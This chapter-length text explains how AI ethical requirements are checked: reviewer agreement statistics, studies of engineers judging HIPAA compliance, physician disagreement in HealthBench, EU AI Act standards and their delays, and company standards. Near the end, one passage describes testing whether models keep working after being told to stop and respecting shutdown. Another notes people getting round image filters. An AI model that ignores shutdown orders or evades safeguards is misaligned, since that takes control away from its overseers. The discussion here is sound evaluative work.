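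Sanderson and colleagues conclude that software engineers may need help from "a range of specialists and domain experts" to analyse and verify ethical requirements. They base this suggestion on a handful of remarks and did not compare teams that used specialists with teams that did not. Experiments on legal compliance test part of the suggestion better.

### What each specialist can judge

A specialist can judge only what the team provides. The table describes typical arrangements, and the details will vary between organisations.

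| Role | What they receive | What they can judge | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | A description of the system, its data and its purpose | Whether the system, as described, would comply with the law | Whether the description is accurate |
| Data protection officer | Records of what personal data the organisation holds, why, and who can see it | Whether the purposes and safeguards satisfy data protection rules | Whether an attacker could extract personal data from a trained model |
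| Security tester | A threat model, access to the system and a fixed amount of time | Whether the attacks they try succeed | Whether a different attack would succeed |
| Clinician or other domain expert | Examples of the system's output, with the background to each case | Whether each output meets professional standards | What happens to people who act on the output |
| Ethicist | The project's aims, the people affected and the proposed trade-offs | Whether the reasons for a choice are sound, and whose interests it neglects | Whether the people affected accept the choice, or whether the system carries it out |
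| Affected user | The system itself, or a decision about them | Whether it was understandable, useful or harmful to them | How many other people have the same experience |

A legal opinion interprets a rule, but it relies on someone else's measurement of the system. Suppose the lender's analysts report a 4-point gap between two groups' approval rates, and a lawyer advises that a gap of this size is lawful. If the analysts left out everyone who applied online, the real gap might be 9 points, and the advice would not cover the lender's actual system even if the legal reasoning was faultless. The lender therefore needs both the opinion and a sound measurement. It should also record which facts the lawyer relied on, so that it can ask for new advice when those facts change.

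Besides grading outputs, domain experts are often the best people to check domain assumptions, the beliefs about the world that connect an output to an outcome. In the grass project, a soil scientist could say whether nutrients already in the ground would keep leaking into streams for years, and an agricultural adviser might know whether farmers decide on fertiliser before the forecast arrives. Testing the software would not answer either question. One CSIRO interviewee said that when a model imitates an existing process, expert judgement is also necessary to decide how closely the model's predictions match that process.

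The word "ethicist" can refer to people who do quite different jobs. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs in industry. They identified seven occupations, including data scientists who test models against fairness measures, policy analysts who interpret regulations, and managers who run ethics programmes. A requirement that "an ethicist approves the system" could therefore mean a statistical test in one company and a policy review in another. A verifiable version would specify what the person must examine and what would lead them to refuse approval.

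### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Before relying on one specialist's verdict, a team should find out whether another specialist would give the same one. Suppose two clinicians review the same 100 chatbot replies. Each passes 75, but they disagree on 20.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| A fails | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who passed three-quarters of the replies at random would also agree fairly often. They would both pass 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, and both fail 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, which makes 62.5% altogether. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

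κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two clinicians were therefore a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that they often disagreed about which replies to fail, since B failed only 15 of the 25 that A failed.

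The correction matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose each clinician passes 95 of the 100 replies and they agree on 92. Each then fails five replies, but they have only one of these in common, so kappa is only about 0.16. Both clinicians pass 91 replies, and 99 replies pass with at least one of them. If the requirement is that clinicians find at least 95% of replies appropriate, the chatbot fails if both have to approve a reply and passes if one approval is enough. The requirement therefore has to specify how to combine the verdicts.

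Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two lawyers who trained at the same firm might make the same mistakes and still have a kappa of 1.

### How well software engineers judge legal compliance

Lawyers are expensive, so companies have a reason to let engineers decide which requirements comply with the law. Massey, Smith and colleagues tested how well engineers do this in *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions* (2011). The participants were 32 graduate students who had taken or were taking a software engineering course. They judged whether each of 31 requirements for iTrust, an open-source electronic health records system, met its obligations under a section of the rules that implement HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. They had 45 minutes, the legal text, a glossary, and a list linking each requirement to the relevant passages.

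A short tutorial showed the students how subtle the task could be. The rules require a unique name or number for tracking each user. A requirement that lets users change their ID could break this rule, because two people might end up with the same ID. Adding "so long as the user ID remains unique" is not enough, because if one user gives up an ID and another later adopts it, the access logs will list two people under the same ID.

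Three of the researchers, one of whom had a law degree, supplied the reference answers. They judged the 31 requirements separately, disagreed on 12, and settled every disagreement in a one-hour meeting. For example, one requirement said that iTrust must log each new employee account. Two of the researchers thought this satisfied the rule until the third argued that the rule's broad wording also covered failed attempts to create an account.

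Massey, in *Legal Requirements Metrics for Compliance Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, reports two further studies with the same materials. One repeated the experiment with 34 new students. The other tested a possible remedy, a structured group discussion called Wideband Delphi. Fourteen students judged the requirements alone at home, then met to discuss and vote on each one. The published rates imply that the experts considered 16 requirements compliant and 15 noncompliant, which gives these counts:

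| Study | How the students decided | Compliant requirements they accepted (of 16) | Noncompliant requirements they caught (of 15) | Correct verdicts (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 32 students | Majority of individual verdicts | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Second, 34 students | Majority of individual verdicts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Third, 14 students | Group discussion | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Someone who accepted every requirement without reading it would have got 16 right, only one fewer than the first group. That group accepted 12 of the 15 noncompliant requirements. The students also barely agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two reviewers, was 0.08 in the first study and 0.11 in the second, compared with 0.52 among the experts before their meeting.

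Discussion made the students more cautious but not clearly better at telling compliant requirements from noncompliant ones. The group caught 12 noncompliant requirements but also rejected 11 that the experts considered compliant. If a company had used this group to decide what to send to a lawyer, the lawyer would have received 23 of the 31 requirements, and three of the eight not sent would have been noncompliant.

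The format may have contributed to this caution. The moderator opened each discussion by asking someone who thought the requirement noncompliant to explain why. The group also agreed to reject any requirement if its verdict was not unanimous. That happened seven times, but a majority vote would have rejected six of those anyway. Before they met, these students had also rejected more requirements than the earlier groups.

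These studies support the case for expert help, but they have limits. The participants were students, although several in the third study also worked as software engineers, and most had been taught only briefly about legal compliance. The reference answers came from three people who had worked together before and had never built a commercial health record system. Other lawyers might have settled some of the 12 disputed cases differently. However, Massey and colleagues deliberately chose a technical section of the rules, which should have favoured engineers, and they expect engineers to do worse on less technical law.

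### Physicians who write and apply the criteria

In health care, experts can write criteria in advance for other people or software to apply. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians, does this for conversations about health. Each criterion describes something that a good reply should include or avoid, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

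Other researchers can reuse the criteria that physicians write. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Physicians had written about 85% of these criteria for a specific conversation, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checked each criterion separately, which would have taken physicians a very long time. However, the physicians wrote the criteria for conversations, and a search summary usually can't ask the reader a question first. A team that reuses expert criteria should ask an expert whether the criteria suit the new product.

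Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing a model's reply with one of the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.36.

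Replacing a few unusual graders would not help much. Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians whose grading was out of line with the rest, and the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information was more important:

| What was uncertain in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself | 13.4% |
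| Something that more context or clearer wording could settle | 28.0% |

A physician may find it hard to judge advice about a child's fever, for instance, without knowing the child's age. Fuller test cases are therefore a promising way to reduce disagreement, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Most of the rest remains unexplained, partly because 94% of the cases had just two graders and nobody graded the same case twice. Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently on another day.

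Such disagreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the right diagnosis about 75% of the time overall but only 48% in borderline cases. In field trials of a psychiatric manual, clinicians' agreement on diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28, even with structured criteria. A wellbeing requirement that depends on a clinician's diagnosis would be subject to the same uncertainty.

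### When software applies the experts' criteria

Because physicians cannot grade every reply, OpenAI and others use language models as graders and test them against physicians' verdicts. A common score is macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it does not, and is 1 if the grader matches the physicians every time. As a grader on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians when compared with one another.

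An automated grader can outscore physicians on this test without having better medical judgement. Suppose 80% of physicians would pass a borderline reply. Two physicians chosen at random agree about it 68% of the time (64% both pass it, 4% both fail it). A grader that always passes the reply agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. It scores higher because it gives the majority verdict, which may be wrong.

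Changing the grader can also change the result. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for specific conversations but stricter on the 34 consensus criteria, so no single correction would make their scores comparable. A requirement that sets a minimum HealthBench score should therefore name the grader and its version.

### The clinicians who graded ChatGPT

OpenAI built a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Clinicians from this network helped the company improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies with those of earlier models.

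OpenAI reports that these clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. It does not report kappa or the share of replies they judged desirable, which is needed to calculate it. If they judged half the replies desirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged 80% desirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The reported rate could therefore reflect moderate agreement or agreement close to chance.

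The clinicians' comparison still has some value despite their disagreement, because random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between two models, not create one. The disagreement is a bigger problem for an absolute requirement, such as "95% of replies are appropriate", because the result may depend heavily on which clinicians the company asks.

### Why expert advice comes late or has little effect

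Specialists often see a system only after the team has made its main decisions. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU, including four legal and compliance staff from auditing businesses, about data quality. The interviewees described unclear boundaries between technical and legal teams, and a tendency to deal with problems only when an audit exposed them. If a lawyer finds during an audit that the team had no right to use some of its training data, the team may have to train a new model, whereas the same advice before training might only have required a different dataset.

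Engineers in the study also wanted to know which steps, records and checks would be enough to show compliance, so in effect they were asking for fit criteria. Legal staff may be unable to set these alone, because a sensible threshold depends on what the data can show.

Differences in vocabulary can mislead even specialists in legal requirements. Under the HIPAA rules, if an "addressable" measure is not reasonable and appropriate for an organisation's system, the organisation may replace it with an equivalent or sometimes omit it with an explanation. When a student asked about the term, the researchers replied that the general concept must be present but that engineers could choose some of the details. Massey's thesis later acknowledged that this answer was an inadvertent misrepresentation. A development team without a lawyer will probably make this mistake too.

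Some disputes about legal compliance depend on how the system is designed. The students in the discussion group spent more than six minutes on a requirement about emails to employees without reaching a unanimous verdict. They could not agree whether an employee who was also a patient would have one account or two. A lawyer could not have answered that question from the HIPAA text, but someone who knew iTrust's design might have answered it in seconds. Engineers and lawyers therefore need to discuss at least some requirements together.

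Specialists may also lack the power to act on what they find. Wang and Groth cite earlier research on informal "compliance champions", who translate between legal and technical staff but often have few resources and no formal authority. Rismani and Moon cite similar problems for ethics staff, including incentives that conflict with their work. For the loan system, a sales manager with a launch date to meet may overrule a reviewer who can only recommend a delay. A process requirement could prevent this by barring the lender from releasing the system without the reviewer's written approval.

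Specialists with formal authority still depend on their employer. A lender's lawyer may reasonably concentrate on whether the lender would lose in court rather than on whether it treats applicants fairly. EU law forbids employers to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, but most other specialists inside a company have less protection. Outside experts can face pressure too, because a company that dislikes their findings can hire someone else next time. OpenAI describes the clinicians who graded its model as independent, but the company built the network they belong to and chose the conversations they reviewed.

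Smaller companies often cannot afford specialist staff and have to rely on consultants or free guidance. Large companies can also find it hard to involve more people. Deng and colleagues found that AI practitioners had begun to work with domain experts and users but often struggled to involve them meaningfully.

### Other remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have also tried to give engineers better tools. In a 2011 study, Massey and colleagues tried to predict the experts' verdicts from simple features of the legal text and requirements, such as the number of cross-references and exceptions in the relevant passages. Their original formula did no better than guessing. They then fitted a statistical model to the experts' answers and tested it on requirements left out of the fitting. It correctly classified 10 of the 16 compliant requirements and 12 of the 15 noncompliant ones.

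The model gave 22 correct verdicts in total, more than any group of students. It might help a company decide which requirements to show a lawyer first. But it does not interpret the law, and it missed three noncompliant requirements. It was also tested on only 31 requirements from one section of HIPAA, so whether it would work elsewhere is unknown.

Massey's *Publications*, a list of papers with abstracts, describes a 2014 study in which 17 technologists and policy analysts used a guide to types of ambiguity while reading 104 lines of legal text. On average, each participant found about 33 ambiguities in 50 minutes, or roughly one every three lines. Finding an ambiguity does not resolve it, but it gives a lawyer a specific question about one phrase, which is easier to answer than a general question about whether a system complies.

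In 2013, Patrick Morrison and colleagues proposed that organisations subject to the same regulation share a set of automated tests. They wrote seven scenarios, based on American rules for health records, in a restricted form of English that software could run. They also wrote code to connect the scenarios to three existing record systems. Lawyers could review such scenarios once, and every company under the same rules could then use them. The tests showed that one of the three systems, iTrust, did not comply with the regulation. For emergency access to records, however, the researchers found the regulation too unclear to determine whether a system complied.

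## How laws and standards supply criteria, and when they leave them open

Lawmakers sometimes write unclear rules by accident, as may have happened with emergency access to health records. They also leave phrases open on purpose and expect technical bodies, companies or courts to supply the detail. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from AI systems it classes as high-risk.

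### From "appropriate" accuracy to a number

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of all three qualities and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring, CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses. The loan system would therefore be high-risk in the EU, but the grass-yield forecaster probably would not be, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

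The Act narrows "appropriate" a little by referring to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission has explained "state of the art" as technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include the latest research. Each explanation replaces one open phrase with another, so an assessor still has no numerical threshold to check the system against.

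Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left European standards bodies to work out the technical details. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN, which covers general standards, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks them for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management. Where applicable, the standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance, which is close to asking for verifiable requirements.

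For accuracy, however, the Commission leaves the threshold to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. It wants the standards to require them to choose metrics and levels, declare them and measure them reliably. The standards should prescribe metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The Commission also defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform its task, so the share of correct answers is only one possible metric.

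Suppose the loan system's provider declares that it approves at least 70% of applicants who would repay. An assessor tests it on 1,000 past applicants who did repay, and it approves 750. The system meets its declared level, but it refused a quarter of the people who deserved a loan, and a competitor's system might refuse only a tenth. The assessor can check whether the system meets the declared level, but the declaration doesn't establish that 70% is appropriate.

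| Stage | What it settles about accuracy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Accuracy must be "appropriate" | The metric and the level |
| Request to the standards bodies | Providers must choose, declare and measure metrics and levels | Which levels are good enough for the risks |
| Accuracy standard, still in development | Possibly the metrics for some kinds of system | Unknown until the text is final |
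| Provider's declaration | The system approves at least 70% of applicants who would repay | Whether 70% is appropriate |
| Assessor's test | The system approved 75% of them | Whether future applicants will resemble past ones |

### What the presumption of conformity covers

A standard gains legal force when the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system built to this "harmonised standard" is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can use another method, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. Lawyers generally regard the presumption as rebuttable, so a regulator with evidence of a fault can still act.

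Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers. A company could follow a standard on logging perfectly and gain no presumption that it meets the Act's accuracy requirements. The Commission requires each standard to include an annex that links its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

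A provider can show in two additional ways that a high-risk AI system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, though neither covers accuracy. One is a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The other is meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. This second route counts only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

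These links between laws are easy to get wrong. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) maps how 14 legal instruments relate to the AI Act and checks each link from both directions. The checks caught six incorrect article references and three inaccurate legal descriptions in the map. Fabiano also points out that a cybersecurity certificate creates only a limited presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and that other product laws use the same certificates differently. A company that relies on a certificate should therefore ask a lawyer exactly which requirements it covers.

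A system can also be presumed to conform without an outsider having examined it. For credit scoring and most other stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that chose the 70% level would also decide, before release, whether that level was appropriate.

### The position in December 2026

The standards are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, shows that the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their boards asked in October 2025 for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026.

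The EU then postponed the duties themselves. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, the main high-risk duties apply from these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

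Legislators' reasons for the delay included the lack of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. For now, the loan system's provider has no binding duty under Article 15.

As of 21 October 2026, the only harmonised standard available for the Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to control its work. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June and had published it by the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

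EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the result as "practical processes which can be verified". The standard sets procedures rather than performance thresholds, so an assessor could check that the loan system's provider has a written method for testing accuracy and has followed it, but would still not know how accurate a loan system has to be. The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are unfinished, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that EN 18286 "changes everything" seems premature. The wording of the Commission's request suggests that the accuracy standard will leave many levels for providers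 to set.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can check its requirements. The extra time could help make them checkable if the remaining standards contain usable criteria.

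At least one of the changes makes testing easier. Data protection law often stops lenders from collecting the ethnic data that a fairness test needs. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias in exceptional cases. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, such as the lender, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A company may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The article sets no fairness threshold, but it removes a legal obstacle to measuring fairness.

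### Who writes the criteria

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC were developing the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know which organisations the experts came from.

In its reply, the European Commission said it monitors the drafting and reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. Its officials attend meetings as non-voting observers and can object if a draft does not meet the law's requirements, but otherwise the standards bodies decide the technical content. The Commission had already told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its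 legal effect.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful, but urged the Commission to encourage more transparency from the standards bodies (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Choosing a threshold, like choosing a fairness measure, is partly a decision about who is harmed by errors. A committee can make that decision for everyone by setting the threshold, or leave it to the provider, but refused applicants may have little say either way.

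They may also have trouble getting access to the criterion, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission accepts that people may request access to the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

### Checking a process or checking a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It has a similar purpose to EN 18286, but it was not written for the AI Act and gives no presumption of conformity. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assess the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones it needs and must justify any it leaves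 out.

An auditor can verify all of this from documents and interviews. But the certificate applies to how the organisation manages AI. One lender might limit the gap in approval rates between groups to 2 percentage points and another to 20. Both could pass if each had followed the standard in setting its limit, measured the gap and acted on the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to set objectives for AI that are measurable "if practicable". A company could use this exception for wellbeing, the hardest aim to measure. It could then be certified without having a test for whether it meets its wellbeing objective.

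| | Management-system standard | Product requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Example | ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 | "Approval rates among applicants who would repay differ by at most 5 points" |
| What the assessor examines | Policies, records, audits and staff | The system's decisions |
| What a pass shows | The organisation has a working procedure | The tested version met the limit on the test data |
| What a pass can hide | A bad system behind good procedures | A good result that nobody is responsible for maintaining |
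| Effect of a new model | The certificate may remain valid | The team has to repeat the test |

Meeting a product requirement is more direct evidence that an aim has been achieved than passing a process check. But process checks can give regulators and customers some confidence in a company's own testing, which they need when the company replaces its model every month and cannot wait for an outside assessor each time.

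The 2026 regulation moved Article 4 of the AI Act further towards requiring steps rather than results. The European Parliament and Council described the original article as an obligation to ensure that staff understood AI well enough for their work. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, and the new text says they need not guarantee any particular level. For example, an inspector can check that a lender held a training course, but the lender no longer has to show that its loan officers learned from it.

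### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Companies also write their own standards. Microsoft published version 2 of its *Responsible AI Standard* in June 2022. It has 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Each goal contains requirements for product teams, and these differ a good deal in what an assessor could check.

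| Goal | What a team must do, in brief | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI interaction | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | A condition on the product |
| Impact assessment | Complete an assessment early, have it reviewed and update it at least once a year | A process requirement with a deadline |
| Quality of service | Choose groups, metrics and targets, then test the system against them | A test whose limits the team sets |
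| Privacy, security and accessibility (three goals) | Follow Microsoft's separate policy on each subject | A reference to another document |

The quality-of-service goal, which comes under fairness, requires a team to identify the demographic groups its system might serve badly. The team then writes down the metrics, the lowest acceptable performance for any group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Suppose a team building speech recognition sets a minimum of 90% of words correct and a maximum gap of 3 percentage points. If the system gets 94% of words correct for one accent and 88% for another, it misses both targets.

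The team must then reconsider the design. If the gap remains, the team must document any factors that justify it, such as background noise in the recordings, and tell customers for which groups performance may fall short. Missing a target does not automatically stop the release. A Microsoft team could also avoid the failure by setting a minimum of 85% and a maximum gap of 10 points at the start. The goal therefore makes a fairness claim testable in the same way that Article 15 makes an accuracy claim testable, by requiring the developer to commit to a number but letting the developer choose it.

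The privacy and security goals in Microsoft's standard look much vaguer when read on their own, because they consist of little more than an instruction to follow other policies. This resembles the "shall comply with" wording that INCOSE criticises, but Microsoft's references are more defensible if the other policies contain specific conditions, since repeating those conditions in two places could lead to contradictions. However, an outsider can verify the references only by reading those policies. A company standard may cover a subject briefly because the company has neglected it or because it already had detailed rules on it, and the second explanation is more likely for privacy and security.

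Wellbeing is not among the six headings. Microsoft addresses it indirectly by requiring extra review of systems that could cause physical or psychological injury. This requirement covers serious harm to users but gives teams no target for improving anyone's life.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* sets out how employees should build a system, while its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, of September 2026, describes how the company's own models should behave. As *THE Journal* reported that month, the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability and autonomy, and says a model should let people shut it down. If a model can finish a task only by getting round a rule, it should leave the task unfinished.

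Parts of Microsoft's draft code are easier to test than "appropriate human oversight". For example, testers could order a model to stop in the middle of 300 varied tasks and count how often it carried on. "Human control comes before capability" is harder to test, because it ranks two values without describing the cases in which they conflict. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to judge the code by how any model behaves.

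### When leaving a norm open makes sense

An open phrase can be a sensible choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing a law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what people may do before they act. A "standard", such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision until afterwards. Here, "open norm" replaces Kaplow's "standard" to avoid confusion with technical standards, which may contain fixed limits that he would call rules.

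Writing a rule takes time and money because someone has to study the subject and settle the details in advance. Open norms are expensive to use, since each company needs advice about what the norm means and a regulator or court has to work out the answer in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better when the same question comes up often.

Suppose a rule on the accuracy of loan systems costs €500,000 to write and €5,000 each time someone applies it. An open norm costs €50,000 to write and €20,000 per use. After n uses, the total costs are:

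rule: 500,000 + 5,000n

open norm: 50,000 + 20,000n

They are equal when 450,000 = 15,000n, which gives n = 30.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the open norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €550,000 | €250,000 |
| 30 | €650,000 | €650,000 |
| 100 | €1,000,000 | €2,050,000 |
| 1,000 | €5,500,000 | €20,050,000 |

Uses count towards the 30 only if the same rule could sensibly apply to them all. The EU may have thousands of high-risk systems, but one accuracy threshold could not serve exam scoring, surgery and credit. Many lenders assess loans in similar ways, so a detailed rule for credit scoring could quickly save more than it cost to write. For a type of surgical system that only three companies in Europe make, it may be cheaper to require "appropriate" accuracy and assess each product carefully.

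The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. A fixed limit will sometimes forbid a good system or allow a bad one. If the rule is wrong in one use out of 20, and each mistake costs the people affected €100,000, its mistakes add €5,000 to the average cost of a use. If the open norm is wrong in only one use out of 50, its mistakes add €2,000. The rule then becomes cheaper after 38 uses instead of 30. But if the rule is wrong in one use out of five, its cost per use rises to €25,000, compared with €22,000 for the open norm, and it never becomes cheaper.

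Rules about AI may also go out of date quickly. If technical progress forced the EU to rewrite the rule from scratch after every 25 uses, it would never reach the 30 uses it needs to break even. Open norms can become cheaper over time, because later companies can learn from published decisions what the words mean. If an open norm's cost per use fell to €8,000 after the first ten cases, the rule would need 110 uses to break even.

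More than three years after the Commission's first request, CEN and CENELEC had completed one standard for the AI Act. Neither total includes the harm that faulty credit scores do to people in the meantime, or shows who pays. Public bodies and volunteers bear much of the cost of writing a rule, while companies pay for advice on an open norm, and a large bank can afford €20,000 more easily than a start-up can.

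A new EU ban shows why a law might leave its criteria open. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards even if it never intended that use. The European Parliament and Council give examples, including filters and training a model to refuse, but make none compulsory. A fixed list could become useless once people learned to get round the filters on it. However, a provider has to guess how far it must reduce the risk, because the official explanation requires only that safeguards prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" it.

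Legislators can also combine the two approaches. The 2026 regulation withdrew the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after release. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The presumption of conformity similarly attaches an optional rule to an open norm. A provider with an ordinary loan system could follow the rule and spend much less on advice, while one with an unusual system could make its own case that its accuracy is appropriate. No such rule is available for accuracy yet, and a future rule will save providers little if it only tells them to choose a number.

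## Checking requirements after release, and when a measure stops tracking the aim

A test result describes one version of a system on one set of data, and either can change soon after release. Lu and colleagues found that teams at CSIRO tended to assess risk at one step of development and then forget about it. The remark they quote in support comes from the participant who described a lengthy privacy impact assessment, and it doesn't show whether the team ever repeated it. Participants also differed over how long a developer's responsibility lasts. One said that whether a system still works in ten years is "not under our control". Another pointed out that a disease-risk model built on ten-year-old data does not represent current risks.

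Later studies of documents and code give firmer evidence that follow-up is rare. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 AI guidelines with ten model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Ten of the guidelines asked developers to explain how they would keep a model accurate over time, but none of the model cards did so. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 340 logging statements, the lines of code that record information while a program runs, from 85 projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. About 73% recorded no metric and 5% recorded performance measures such as accuracy. The researchers found none that recorded fairness measures or the privacy limit ε. Companies may log more in their private products,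 but an auditor could not have checked fairness or privacy from the logs in this sample.

### Following one requirement through a model update

To repeat a check, a team needs to know which requirement it tests, which version of the system passed, and what data was used. Lu and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the data, model, code and configuration together, because a change to any of them can change the result.

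Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present VNVSPEC, open-source software that stores the links between requirements and test results in a form other programs can read. Their main example is a service that diagnoses diseases from medical images. The chain has four links:

1. The user requirement is that the service shall not return a diagnosis when the image quality is outside the range it was designed for.
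2. The technical requirement adds a metric and a threshold. A neural network gives each image a blur score, the service refuses any image that scores above 0.35, and it must refuse 100% of blurred images.
3. The test runs the service on a set of blurred images and counts the refusals.
4. The evidence record logs the verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive), the time, and details such as the scores.

Suppose that the team retrains the network on images from two more hospitals. These results are invented:

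| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses on sharp images | 91% | 93% |
| Blurred images in the test | 200 | 200 |
| Lowest blur score among them | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Blurred images refused | 200 | 194 |
| Verdict on the technical requirement | Pass | Fail |

A team that tracked only diagnostic accuracy would have released the new version, which is better on sharp images but accepts six blurred ones. VNVSPEC can compare reports from before and after a change, and would list this requirement as a regression.

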